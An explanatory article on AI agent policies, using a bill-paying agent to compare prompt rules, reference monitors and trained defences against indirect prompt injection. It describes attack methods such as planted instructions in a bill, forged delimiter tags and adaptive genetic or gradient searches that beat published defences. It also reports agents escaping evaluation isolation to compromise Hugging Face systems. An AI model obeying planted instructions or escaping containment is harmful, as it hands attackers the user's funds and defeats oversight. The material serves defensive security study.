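# How to write policies for AI agents: prompts, structured data, code and rule languages, and which of them can be enforced

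## What is an agent policy, and what does enforcing one require?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, which are programs that read a file, send an email or move money. The model produces text, including requests to run tools, and ordinary software around the model carries out those requests and feeds the results back in. An agent policy is a set of rules on which of these actions the agent may take and under which conditions. Operators write policies in forms ranging from a paragraph of English in the model's instructions to a formal language with its own interpreter. These forms differ in what they can express and, more importantly for security, in whether anything stops the agent when it is about to break a rule.

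### One turn of a payments agent

A firm might let an agent pay its bills. Before the agent starts work, the operator writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request in the model's input, and the software adds a description of each tool. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test environment for attacks on agents, which includes a banking task where a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a text file.

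The model receives the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the request as one text, and produces a tool call containing the names of the file-reading tool and the file. The surrounding software, not the model, parses the call, opens the file and appends its contents (the tool result) to the model's input. The model then runs again on the longer text and produces a second call, for a payment, with an account number and an amount. The software makes the transfer and appends the bank's reply. The model runs once more and produces a message telling the user that the payment has gone through.

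By the second call, the input contains text from people with very different levels of authority. The operator wrote the system prompt, the user wrote the request, and a supplier, or somebody posing as one, wrote the bill. As Debenedetti and colleagues point out, a language model has no formal way of distinguishing instructions from data, so a sentence in the bill telling the model to pay some other account may work just as if the user had typed it. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and test applications built on GPT-4. The attacker needs no direct access to the system, because web pages, incoming emails and imported code can all carry the instructions. Greshake and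 colleagues found that text on a web page works even when a human reader cannot see it.

Older kinds of software had the same problem and largely solved it by separating instructions from data. Processors can mark a region of memory as data that must never run, and databases accept a query separately from the user's input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, notes that language models lack this separation because trusted and untrusted text reach the model as a single stream of tokens.

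Suppose the firm now settles on four rules for its agent:

- **R1:** pay only accounts that the user has named or already paid.
- **R2:** pay no more than 500 euros a day without the user's confirmation.
- **R3:** send no customer data outside the firm once the agent has read untrusted text.
- **R4:** do not pay a bill that looks wrong.

The attack is a bill file with a planted instruction to pay another account. R1 should stop it, since the user has never named or paid the attacker's account. R2 limits the loss if R1 fails. R3 covers a different theft, in which the planted instruction is to email the customer list rather than send money. R4 covers forged or inflated bills that contain no instruction to the model.

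R1 delays some legitimate payments. If the user says only "pay the bill in this file", the account number comes from the file and not from the user, so a legitimate bill from a new supplier can't be paid until the user confirms the account.

### A policy as a function

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a definition that makes clear what each rule needs to know. A policy $j$ is a function

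$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

where $A$ is the agent's identity, including whatever the organisation has registered about it, such as its purpose and owner. $P_i$ is the path so far: every completed step with its input and output. $s^*$ is the proposed next action, with its type and arguments but without its output, which does not exist yet. $\Sigma$ is state that several agents share, for facts that no single run contains. The result is the probability that carrying out $s^*$ would violate the policy. A separate decision function turns that score into an intervention: let the action pass, pause it (to ask a human, for instance), or block it and end the task.

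Kaptein and colleagues expect most rules in practice to be yes-or-no conditions on what has happened so far, and such rules don't need the probability. Combining the two steps gives a simpler definition, in which a policy is a function that takes the agent's identity, the history, the proposed action and the outside state, and returns allow, deny or ask. They say the function has to be deterministic so that an auditor can reproduce a decision from the log.

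The four rules draw on different inputs:

| Rule | Proposed action | History of this run | Outside state |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, known accounts | the recipient | accounts the user typed | accounts the user paid before |
| R2, daily limit | the amount | any confirmation by the user | the day's total over all runs |
| R3, customer data | whether data leaves the firm, and which | whether untrusted text came in | which records are customer data |
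| R4, bills that look wrong | the payment | the text of the bill | earlier bills, perhaps, plus a judgement |

A list of permitted tools cannot express any of these, because it can only give the agent the payment tool or withhold it. Access control usually considers only who is acting and the type of action. Kaptein and colleagues treat this as the special case in which a policy ignores history, arguments and shared state.

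The probabilistic version is less sound than the definition suggests. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores of several policies as $v = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$ and interpret $v$ as the chance that the action violates at least one of them. That interpretation requires the violations to be independent, but violations of rules about the same payment rarely are. Two rules that score 0.3 each give 0.51, so, as they acknowledge, several low scores can block an action that no single rule would block. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments. The one implementation it describes comes from Kyvvu, a vendor with which the lead author is affiliated, and the implementation's scores are severity ratings that nobody has yet calibrated against real violations.

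### The form of a rule and what evaluates it

Whether a rule is enforced depends on what evaluates it, not on the format it is written in. Suppose the operator writes R2 as JSON, a common text format for structured data, with a daily limit field set to 500, and pastes it into the system prompt. No program compares any payment with that number. The model processes the JSON like the rest of its input, and its next tool call may or may not stay within the limit. This is still a prompt policy, meaning a policy that the operator gives to the model as text and trusts the model to follow. If the operator moves the same JSON into a file that the payment software checks before each transfer, the software enforces the limit.

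Kaptein and colleagues say that prompting "is not a case at all" of their function. A prompt changes which actions the model is likely to propose, but nothing then computes a verdict on the action it does propose. They also separate voluntary from enforced compliance. A firm could write R1 as code and offer it to the agent as a "check this payment" tool that the system prompt tells the model to call first. Even if the code is flawless, compliance is still voluntary because the model can skip the call.

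Operators can write a policy in four main forms. A prompt policy is text in the model's input, usually in the system prompt. Structured data, such as a permission file, lists allowed tools and limits on their arguments, which a fixed program looks up. Program code is a function that the surrounding software runs before each tool call, and it can perform any computation on the agent's history. A rule language, such as Cedar or a dialect of Datalog, is a small language made for policies. A policy engine evaluates the rules against facts about the proposed action.

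The evaluator can also be a second language model. According to *Tether* (2026), which presents a monitor for command-line agents, many production systems have a second model review each proposed command before it runs. Such a reviewer can therefore block a command, but its verdicts are still the output of a language model.

### The reference monitor

The standard design for a check that binds comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that one of those users was malicious and could run any program. The answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. Anderson set three conditions:

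- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that the attacker can alter protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that gets to skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism, and somebody then has to verify that program too.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise there is no basis for claiming that the other two conditions hold.

Anderson's example of a failure was a commercial Honeywell computer of the time, running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. The operating system couldn't count as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to verify.

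In an agent, the language model takes the place of the malicious user's program. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats every process, so that the security argument assumes nothing about how the model behaves. *APPA* (2026), a design for controlling how information moves through an agent, also places the model outside the trusted part, which contains the monitor and the declared descriptions of the tools. The model can propose any call but cannot create the permission for one. In the payments example, the monitor would sit between the model's tool call and the bank, and the bank password would be on the monitor's side. A language model that enforces a policy on itself from its own prompt meets none of Anderson's conditions.

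Complete checking is harder for agents than the diagram suggests, because an agent that can write and run code may reach the bank's interface by a route that bypasses the monitor. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this and call enforcement an assumption about the agent's environment, not a proven fact. Since the text of a shell command is a poor guide to its effects, *Tether* traces the system calls the command makes to work out whether it read, copied or uploaded something. Tampering is also a concern. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

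The "ask" outcome needs as much care as "deny". *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an agent that may send a message only after its user approves, where the approval covers the next message whatever it contains. After the user approves, a planted instruction can make the agent send the attacker's message first. That uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the message the user intended. For R2, a confirmation should therefore name the exact account and amount, because a general "yes, go ahead" protects the user much less.

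A monitor also needs a default for when it lacks a fact. Suppose the service that stores past payees is down when the agent proposes a payment to an account that the user has not typed. The monitor cannot evaluate R1, and if it fails closed, it refuses the payment. The classic argument for failing closed comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which advises designers to grant access by explicit permission and refuse everything else. They reason that if a permission is missing by mistake, a legitimate user is refused and complains, whereas a missing prohibition allows access that should be refused, and nobody may notice in normal use. The same choice arises when the whole policy engine goes down, and Kaptein and colleagues accept only blocking as the default wherever regulation requires guarantees.

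### Which policies a monitor can enforce

A monitor sees only the steps taken so far and the one now proposed. In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what follows for any mechanism that watches a program run and halts it before a forbidden step. Write $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ for "the run $\sigma$ is acceptable". Such a mechanism can enforce a policy only if:

1. the policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs;
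2. a run that has become unacceptable stays so whatever follows, $\neg\hat{P}(\tau) \Rightarrow \neg\hat{P}(\tau\sigma)$ for every continuation $\sigma$;
3. every violation shows up after finitely many steps, $\neg\hat{P}(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i\, \neg\hat{P}(\sigma[..i])$, where $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps of $\sigma$.

The second condition is necessary because the program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot rely on a later step to repair a bad state. Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, which say that some bad thing never happens. They can include rules that depend on history, such as history-based access control, an example given by Basin et al. (2012). Schneider's monitor halts the program, whereas agent software usually returns a refusal to the model and lets it try something else. Schneider notes that adding this option does not change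 which policies can be enforced.

Schneider gives the example of a policy that forbids sending any message after reading a file. Its monitor needs two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" at the first read, where it has no permitted transition for a send. R3 has the same form, with untrusted text in place of the file and a transfer of customer data to an outside address in place of the send. The hard part is defining "send". Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them deeply buried, and that the definition has to include them all. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a recent case in which the coding agent Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could send data out, but allowed a common network diagnostic command without asking. An injected instruction could use that command to leak secrets.

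Dongol proves a modern relative of the two-state monitor. If the monitor revokes every tool that an injection could call, does so no later than the first untrusted read and never grants the tools back, then an injection gives the attacker no information that the same task without an injection could not have given. Revoking the tools after the read leaves a gap that an injected call can use. The proof comes with conditions, among them that each injection amounts to a single call and that a trusted planner has fixed the agent's steps before any untrusted text arrives. The payments agent above, whose model picks each call as it goes, falls outside it. And an agent that has to answer an email after reading it can no longer do so once the monitor has revoked the sending tool. (A monitor that refuses everything would pass Dongol's test, so one has to measure separately whether the agent still gets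 its work done.)

No such monitor can enforce the policy "the agent pays every bill the user approves". The agent never breaks this rule at any particular point, because it might still pay at the next step. Schneider's example is a seller who must deliver after the customer has paid. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else, but it cannot make the seller deliver. Adding a thirty-day deadline turns the rule into a safety property, but the monitor still cannot enforce it, because halting the agent does not stop the deadline from passing.

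A monitor also cannot enforce information-flow policies exactly, for a different reason. If "send no customer data" means that nothing in an outgoing message may depend on customer data in any way, one run is not enough to check compliance, because whether a message reveals something depends on what the agent would have sent had the data been different. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies the intended one, such as refusing every outside message once the agent has read both customer records and untrusted text, but this also blocks harmless messages. Dongol adds that the exact requirement would be wrong for many useful agents anyway, since an assistant that answers meeting requests has to disclose something about its user's calendar.

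R1 and R2 don't cause this difficulty as long as the monitor has the list of past payees and the running total. Schneider also shows that several monitors running together enforce all of their policies, so the firm can put the account check in one component and the spending limit in another.

Even then, the guarantee depends on having the right rules and accurate facts. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' tool calls, aims to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately. But a monitor that correctly looks up an address in a corrupted directory will still approve the wrong address, and no monitor can enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down. The firm did write down R4, but "looks wrong" is not a condition that a program can compute. The firm could substitute a checkable condition, such as the amount being more than a fifth above the supplier's previous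 bill. A monitor would enforce that, but it would also let through a forged 400-euro bill in the name of a supplier who usually charges 390, if the forger can collect from the supplier's usual account.

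## Why does a rule in the prompt not bind the model that reads it?

The firm can apply its four rules most quickly by typing them into the system prompt. This needs no extra software, and R4 ("do not pay a bill that looks wrong") can go in as written, because a language model can at least try to judge whether a bill looks wrong. The attacker again plants an instruction in the bill file to pay another account.

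### From the system prompt to the payment

The agent's software stores the system prompt, the user's request and the contents of the bill as separate messages, each with a role. Before the model runs, the software joins them into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with a special token at the start of each message to mark its role. R1 and the planted instruction are now in the same sequence, perhaps a few hundred tokens apart. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that a conventional model gives a token the same embedding wherever it occurs. The word "pay" therefore starts with the same embedding in the operator's rule and in the attacker's sentence, and the model has to infer from the surrounding text which of the two is an instruction to carry out.

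From this sequence the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again until the tool call is complete. If $x$ is the whole input and $y$ is a tool call made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A payment to the attacker is one possible $y$. R1 lowers its probability because training has made the model likely to follow system prompts, but the planted instruction raises it because training has also made the model likely to follow instructions in general. Nothing compares the account number in $y$ with the accounts the user has named or paid. If $y$ contains the attacker's number, the software has a well-formed payment request and sends it to the bank.

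Always picking the most probable token makes runs more repeatable, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that even deterministic inference can produce a forbidden action when an attacker changes the input.

Role markers do affect the output, because of how models are trained. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), providers deliberately train models to give priority to the more privileged roles. Ordinary training data adds to this effect, since it consists largely of conversations in which the model followed the system prompt. Text after a more privileged marker therefore has more influence on the output. If a software bug or a forged marker makes the bill look like a message from the operator, the attacker's text gains that influence.

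### Attempts to build a privileged channel

The simplest defence is to tell the model which part of its input is data. The software wraps the bill in tags, and the system prompt tells the model never to follow instructions found between them. A variant encodes the untrusted text, for example in a different character scheme, so that all of it looks different from the operator's text. Neither method changes the model's weights. The instruction about the tags is itself a prompt policy, with the same weakness as R1. An attacker who guesses the tags can also write a closing tag into the bill, so that whatever follows appears to be outside the data.

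In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried to close that gap. They compare prompt injection with an old flaw in the telephone network. The network carried control signals and voices over the same line, so a caller could get free calls by playing the right tone into the handset. Engineers fixed the flaw by giving the signals a separate channel.

StruQ has two parts. The first is an ordinary program that takes the instruction and the data as separate inputs and joins them with delimiters made of reserved tokens. It also deletes any text in the data that would produce one of those tokens, repeating until nothing changes, because removing one forged delimiter can join the text around it into another. The second part is fine-tuning on a set of examples, at least half of which are normal. Among the rest, any example with a data part has an extra instruction in that part, sometimes after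 a fake answer and fake delimiters, and the target response answers only the real instruction. Training minimises $-\log p(y_w \mid x)$, where $x$ is the input and $y_w$ is the target response.

The filter guarantees only that no bill can contain the reserved delimiters. The model still has to learn what the delimiters mean, and it learns this only from examples. Chen and colleagues found that hand-written attacks almost never worked on the trained models, but the strongest attacks optimised against them by a program still worked more than half the time.

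Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, blame the training objective. A language model can produce so many different texts that raising the probability of the good response $y_w$ does little to lower that of the bad response $y_l$, the one that obeys the injection. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs, using a method called direct preference optimisation. For any response $y$ to the input, let $r(y)$ be the amount by which this training has so far raised its log probability, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before the training. The loss for one pair is

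$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls as the gap between the two responses widens. A script builds the pairs without human labelling. It takes two examples from an ordinary instruction dataset and pastes the second example's instruction into the first example's data. The first example's answer becomes $y_w$ and the second's becomes $y_l$.

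On Llama-7B, the average log probability of the bad response was about −140 after StruQ's training and as low as −300 after SecAlign's. If those are natural logarithms, −140 is a probability of roughly $10^{-61}$. Optimised attacks still beat the StruQ-trained model more than half the time. An average over simple injected inputs is a poor guide to how a model responds to an input that an attacker has searched for. SecAlign held up much better, with most of the optimised attacks succeeding less than 10% of the time. But neither method searches for the most damaging attack on each example and trains on that, as proper adversarial training would. Chen and colleagues say that existing search methods are too slow for this, so they used simple fixed attacks instead. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) later reported breaking fine-tuned defences of this kind.

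The instruction hierarchy extends the idea from two levels to several. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ranked the system prompt first, then the user's message, then the model's own earlier outputs, and tool results last. They trained an OpenAI model on two kinds of example. In the first kind, the lower-level instructions fit the higher-level ones, and the model should follow them. They made these examples by splitting a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placing the pieces at different levels. In the second kind, the instructions conflict, and the model should answer as if it had never seen the lower-level ones. They treated every instruction in a tool result as conflicting, and trained a second model to write injections that fool the first. They chose not to train the model to ignore all lower-level instructions, because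 that would greatly damage its ability to follow instructions.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also from OpenAI, write the hierarchy as a formula. Start with the set $\mathcal{B}_0$ of all possible responses. For each role in descending order of priority, let $\mathcal{C}_i$ be the responses that its instructions accept:

$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if this is not empty} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

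In the payments example, R1 rules out every payment to an unknown account. Only a payment to the attacker would satisfy the planted instruction, so the intersection of the two sets is empty and the formula discards the instruction. A program that computed these sets before each payment would enforce R1, but no program does this. The formula describes the behaviour that training rewards. Small Python programs grade the model's answers during training, but they don't run once the model is in use.

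The formula also lets some attacks through. A bill might contain an instruction to send an extra 400 euros to a supplier the user has paid before. That doesn't break R1, and on a day with few other payments it doesn't break R2 either, so the formula allows it unless the user's own request excludes it. Wallace and colleagues' stricter treatment of tool results would reject it.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a model on five instruction levels and gives severe violations more weight in the loss. This changes how likely the model is to follow the hierarchy but does not enforce it. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) point out in *NOMOS* that marking, StruQ, SecAlign and the instruction hierarchy all leave the component that executes tool calls unchanged, so it runs whatever call the model finally makes.

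### What repetition does to a small probability

Suppose training has reduced the chance $p$ that a planted instruction succeeds to 1% per attempt. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is $1 - (1-p)^n$, which for 100 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. It passes 50% at the 69th attempt and 99% at the 459th. Cutting $p$ to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to 9.5%, but over 1,000 attempts it is again 63%. In this range, if $p$ falls by a factor of ten, the attacker has to send about ten times as many bills for the same chance of success, and sending a bill costs no more than sending an email.

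The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and is independent of the others. Real attempts may not fit these assumptions, so the actual risk can be higher or lower. Suppose 1% of possible bill texts always fool the model and the other 99% never do. An attacker who sends one text a hundred times still has only a 1% chance of success, because every attempt has the same result. But an attacker who happens to have a working text can use it against every firm that runs the same model in a similar setup, even though the average success rate across all these firms could still be 1%.

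An attacker who adapts succeeds more often than the formula for independent attempts predicts. Guo and colleagues use such an attacker to generate training examples in *IH-Challenge*. It proposes a message, tests it on the current version of the model, gets back a pass or fail with some diagnostics, and revises the message. As an invented example, suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure multiplies the next attempt's chance by 1.05. The chance of at least one success in thirty attempts is then 49%, compared with 26% if every attempt had a 1% chance.

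The attacker may not need to practise on the firm's system. If the firm uses a model whose weights are public, the attacker can run the search on a private copy and send only the finished bill, so the firm sees only one attempt. Chen and colleagues gave their attackers this kind of full access when they tested SecAlign, but noted that real attackers typically lack it. An attacker without a copy has to practise on the live system, where the firm can get some protection by limiting attempts and investigating failures. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably have to hone the attack.

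### Is separation possible in principle?

In a December 2025 post, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never have the kind of fix that SQL injection has. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and the program pastes them into a query. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the user's values separate from the query, so the database cannot interpret a value as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no equivalent step, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. David C advises designers to assume that a successful injection does as much harm as giving the attacker direct access to the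 agent's tools.

StruQ draws the opposite lesson from the same comparison. It treats prompt injection as another case of mixing control and data, so it builds an interface with a separate input for each. But both inputs still enter the model as one sequence, and a learned function determines how the model responds to them. A database parser follows fixed rules instead, so its separation of control and data holds for every input.

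*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, first posted in May 2026, goes further than the NCSC post. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade model-based defences that separate instructions from data. As support, it notes that attackers repeatedly got past model-based defences for image classifiers and have since done the same to language models without much extra effort.

Some researchers have tried to measure separation directly. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, treat a model as a function $g$ of an instruction and some data. They take a task $s$, data $d$ and an unrelated request $x$, called the probe, and define the separation score as

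$$\text{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\; \mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\, x+d),\; g(s+x,\, d)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ measures how different two distributions of outputs are. A model that separates well answers the probe when it is among the instructions and merely processes it when it is in the data. One test task asks for the sentiment of a passage, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" in the output shows that the model answered. The practical score is the share of probes answered as instructions that the model leaves unanswered as data.

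The models in that study date from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern is still useful. GPT-4 scored 21% by default and 95% with tags and a carefully chosen prompt, though it still answered hundreds of probes in the data. Fine-tuning seven open models raised their average score from 37.5% to 95.5%, but it also lowered the share of probes they answered when they should have, from 68% to 50%. Larger and newer models within a family were no better at separating instructions from data. The score is an average over harmless probes that nobody has optimised as attacks, so even 100% would not show that a model is secure.

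Zverev and colleagues suspected from those results that a solution would need a new architecture, and the 2025 *ASIDE* paper, with the same lead author, proposes one. The software labels each token as instruction or data according to its source. For data tokens, the model rotates the embedding by 90 degrees in each pair of coordinates, turning $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$. From the first layer on, "pay" in a bill therefore has a different vector from "pay" in R1, and nothing in the bill can change its label. With ordinary fine-tuning and no security training, separation scores rose by 12 to 44 percentage points over the standard architecture. Attacks succeeded less often, but some still worked, and the tests covered only single exchanges, not agents that call tools in a loop.

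The best recent case for training comes from *IH-Challenge*. After training against an adaptive attacker, GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-priority instruction in 88% of cases when human testers adapted their attacks to it, up from 64%. It also reached the ceiling of OpenAI's internal test of fixed injections against agents, though its general chat scores fell slightly. The paper presents the instruction hierarchy as a way to make progress on several safety and security problems at once. Chen and colleagues had already written that SecAlign's results hint that secure language models "may be possible", in contrast to the difficulty of securing image classifiers. This view directly contradicts *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* on whether that difficulty carries over to language models.

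Neither side has proved its main claim. Some smaller claims hold by construction: StruQ's filter removes the reserved delimiters, ASIDE's labels do not depend on what the bill contains, and a tool without a check runs any valid call. "Always evaded" generalizes from past failures, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* presents it as a conjecture. It looks well supported as a forecast for the next few generations of models, but much weaker as a claim about every possible model. Zverev and colleagues say that experiments can never prove separation impossible with existing techniques. The single token stream doesn't prove it impossible either, because ASIDE shows that a model can receive the distinction between instructions and data with every token, and we don't yet know what later layers could learn to do with it. David C mostly writes "may never", but in one place argues that the risk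 "can't be mitigated".

The optimistic case for these defences lacks an upper bound on how often an attack can succeed. A defence that works only with some probability can still be good. An attacker might guess an encryption key, for example, but cryptographers can calculate how unlikely that is and state the assumptions behind the figure. For a trained model, the available numbers are success rates for attacks that somebody has tried, so nobody running one of these defences can say how likely the worst possible bill is to succeed.

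It is also unclear what a proof of separation should show. A model that ignored its data would separate instructions from data perfectly, but it could not pay a bill, because the payments agent has to take the amount and account number from the file. Other agents have to follow instructions they find while working, such as the documentation for a service they are learning to use. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the right definition of separation as an open question, and adds that hostile data can corrupt the arguments of a tool call even if the agent follows no instruction in it. A forged bill that contains only the attacker's account number is one such attack. Perfect separation would not stop it, because the number is data. The model would still have to remember R1, notice that the user has never named or paid this account, and ask before paying.

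## How often do attackers get past a policy written in the prompt?

Nobody can calculate how likely the worst possible bill is to fool a given model, so researchers attack an agent many times and report the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. The rate varies widely with the model, the task and the attacker's effort. One team tested a well-known prompt defence and measured a rate of about 1% with one kind of attacker and more than 95% with another.

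### AgentDojo and the defences that ship with it

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, the test environment that contains the bill-paying task. Researchers still use it, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on it.

AgentDojo, built by Debenedetti and colleagues, has four simulated settings: a bank, a travel agency, a Slack workspace, and an office suite with email, calendar and files. Each has dummy records and tools that read or change them. The bank has 11 tools, 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals, one of which is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, so the bank has 144 cases. The first version had 629 cases across the four settings, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports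 that there are now over 900.

In each case, the attacker's text goes somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email or a bill. The agent then works on the user's task. When it stops, one short program checks whether the task is done, and another checks whether the attacker's goal is met, for example by looking for a transfer to the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues used programs because a language model judging the results might be misled by the same injection as the agent.

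An agent that does nothing can't be hijacked, so AgentDojo also reports two measures of usefulness. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it still completes the user's task without harmful side effects. PromptGuard, a program that detects injections, throws away any document it flags, even if the agent needs data from it. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes a test in which an agent protected by PromptGuard finished only 16% of the user's tasks under attack.

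In October 2026, Yu and colleagues reported AgentDojo results for gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters that a firm can run on its own machines. With no defence, the standard attack reached its goal in 134 of 288 banking runs, or 46.5%. An attack that they label adaptive did worse, at 34.7% of 144 runs, so the label by itself is no evidence of a stronger attacker. They then ran three of the defences that ship with AgentDojo against the standard attack:

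| Defence on the banking tasks | Attack success | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Spotlighting: delimiters mark the untrusted text | 36.5% | 66.0% | 77.1% |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| Tool filter: the agent gets only the tools its task seems to need | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |

Spotlighting and repeating the request had almost no effect on performance on benign tasks. Each benign figure comes from only 48 runs, so the apparent gain from repeating the request is two runs. But about a third of the attacks still succeeded, which is far too many for an agent with access to a bank account. The tool filter did better because it removes tools, so it isn't really a prompt defence. It also removed some tools that the user's task needed, and it can't protect the bill-paying task, where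 the user and the attacker both need the payment tool. A compiled check outside the model, which Yu and colleagues built themselves, reduced the attack success rate to 0%.

The setting affects how often attacks succeed at least as much as the defence does. Without any defence, 7.3% of attacks on the same model succeeded in the office suite, 10.0% in the travel agency and 70.5% in Slack. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open-weight model, had a similar rate to gemma in the bank (44.1%) but was hijacked in 60.7% of the travel runs. A firm can't infer much about its own payments agent from another model's average.

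These tests are limited evidence about the four rules, for two reasons. First, none of the three shipped defences contains a payment rule like R1. They target the same failure, in which the model follows text in the bill, but the tests don't measure how much an explicit "pay only known accounts" rule would add. Second, AgentDojo's scoring is imperfect. Yu and colleagues found that it scores one Slack goal by the calls the agent issued, so an attack counts as a success even if other software refused every call. It also missed runs in which an injection led the agent to pay somebody the user had paid before, because the money didn't go where the attacker had asked.

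### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that AgentDojo shouldn't become a fixed list of attacks, because it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular one. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted attacks to each of twelve published defences. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

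All the attacks follow one loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, keeps the most promising and uses them to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- a gradient method, which uses the model's internal numbers to decide which tokens to change;
- reinforcement learning, which trains a second language model to write better attacks;
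- a genetic search, in which a language model suggests mutations of earlier attacks;
- a public competition with more than 500 human participants.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take.

Two of the prompt defences were spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a success rate as low as 1% against these defences, but the genetic search had a success rate above 95% against both. Human participants produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that work with and without these defences. One common kind presents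 the attacker's goal as a step the agent must complete before it can do what the user asked. Repeating the user's request helps little against this, because the planted step appears to serve that request.

Training models to resist these attacks did no better. Against Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign for agents, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the genetic search 96%. Attacks on StruQ succeeded in every case tested, although the attacker only had to make the model produce a fixed phrase, which is easier than causing a payment.

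Four of the twelve defences were detectors, separate models that classify text as safe or unsafe. Three of them let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. The attacker received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a real attacker often wouldn't have. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

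MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, and flags a possible injection if the same tool calls appear in both runs. A search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this design and 95% of the time with it, which suggests that most of the search's success didn't depend on knowing the defence. On a selected subset of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69% and the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

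The study shows that the near-zero attack success rates in the original papers depended on the attacks those papers used. Its own figures don't predict how often a criminal with a few hours to spend would succeed. They also don't rank the twelve defences, which were tested on different benchmarks, and the underlying models date from 2025 or earlier.

### What a fixed test set leaves out

The gap between 1% and 95% has a simple structure. Let $C$ be the set of test cases, and let $w(a, c)$ be 1 if attack text $a$ reaches its goal in case $c$ and 0 otherwise, ignoring the randomness in the model's output. A fixed test has one prepared text $a_0(c)$ for each case and reports

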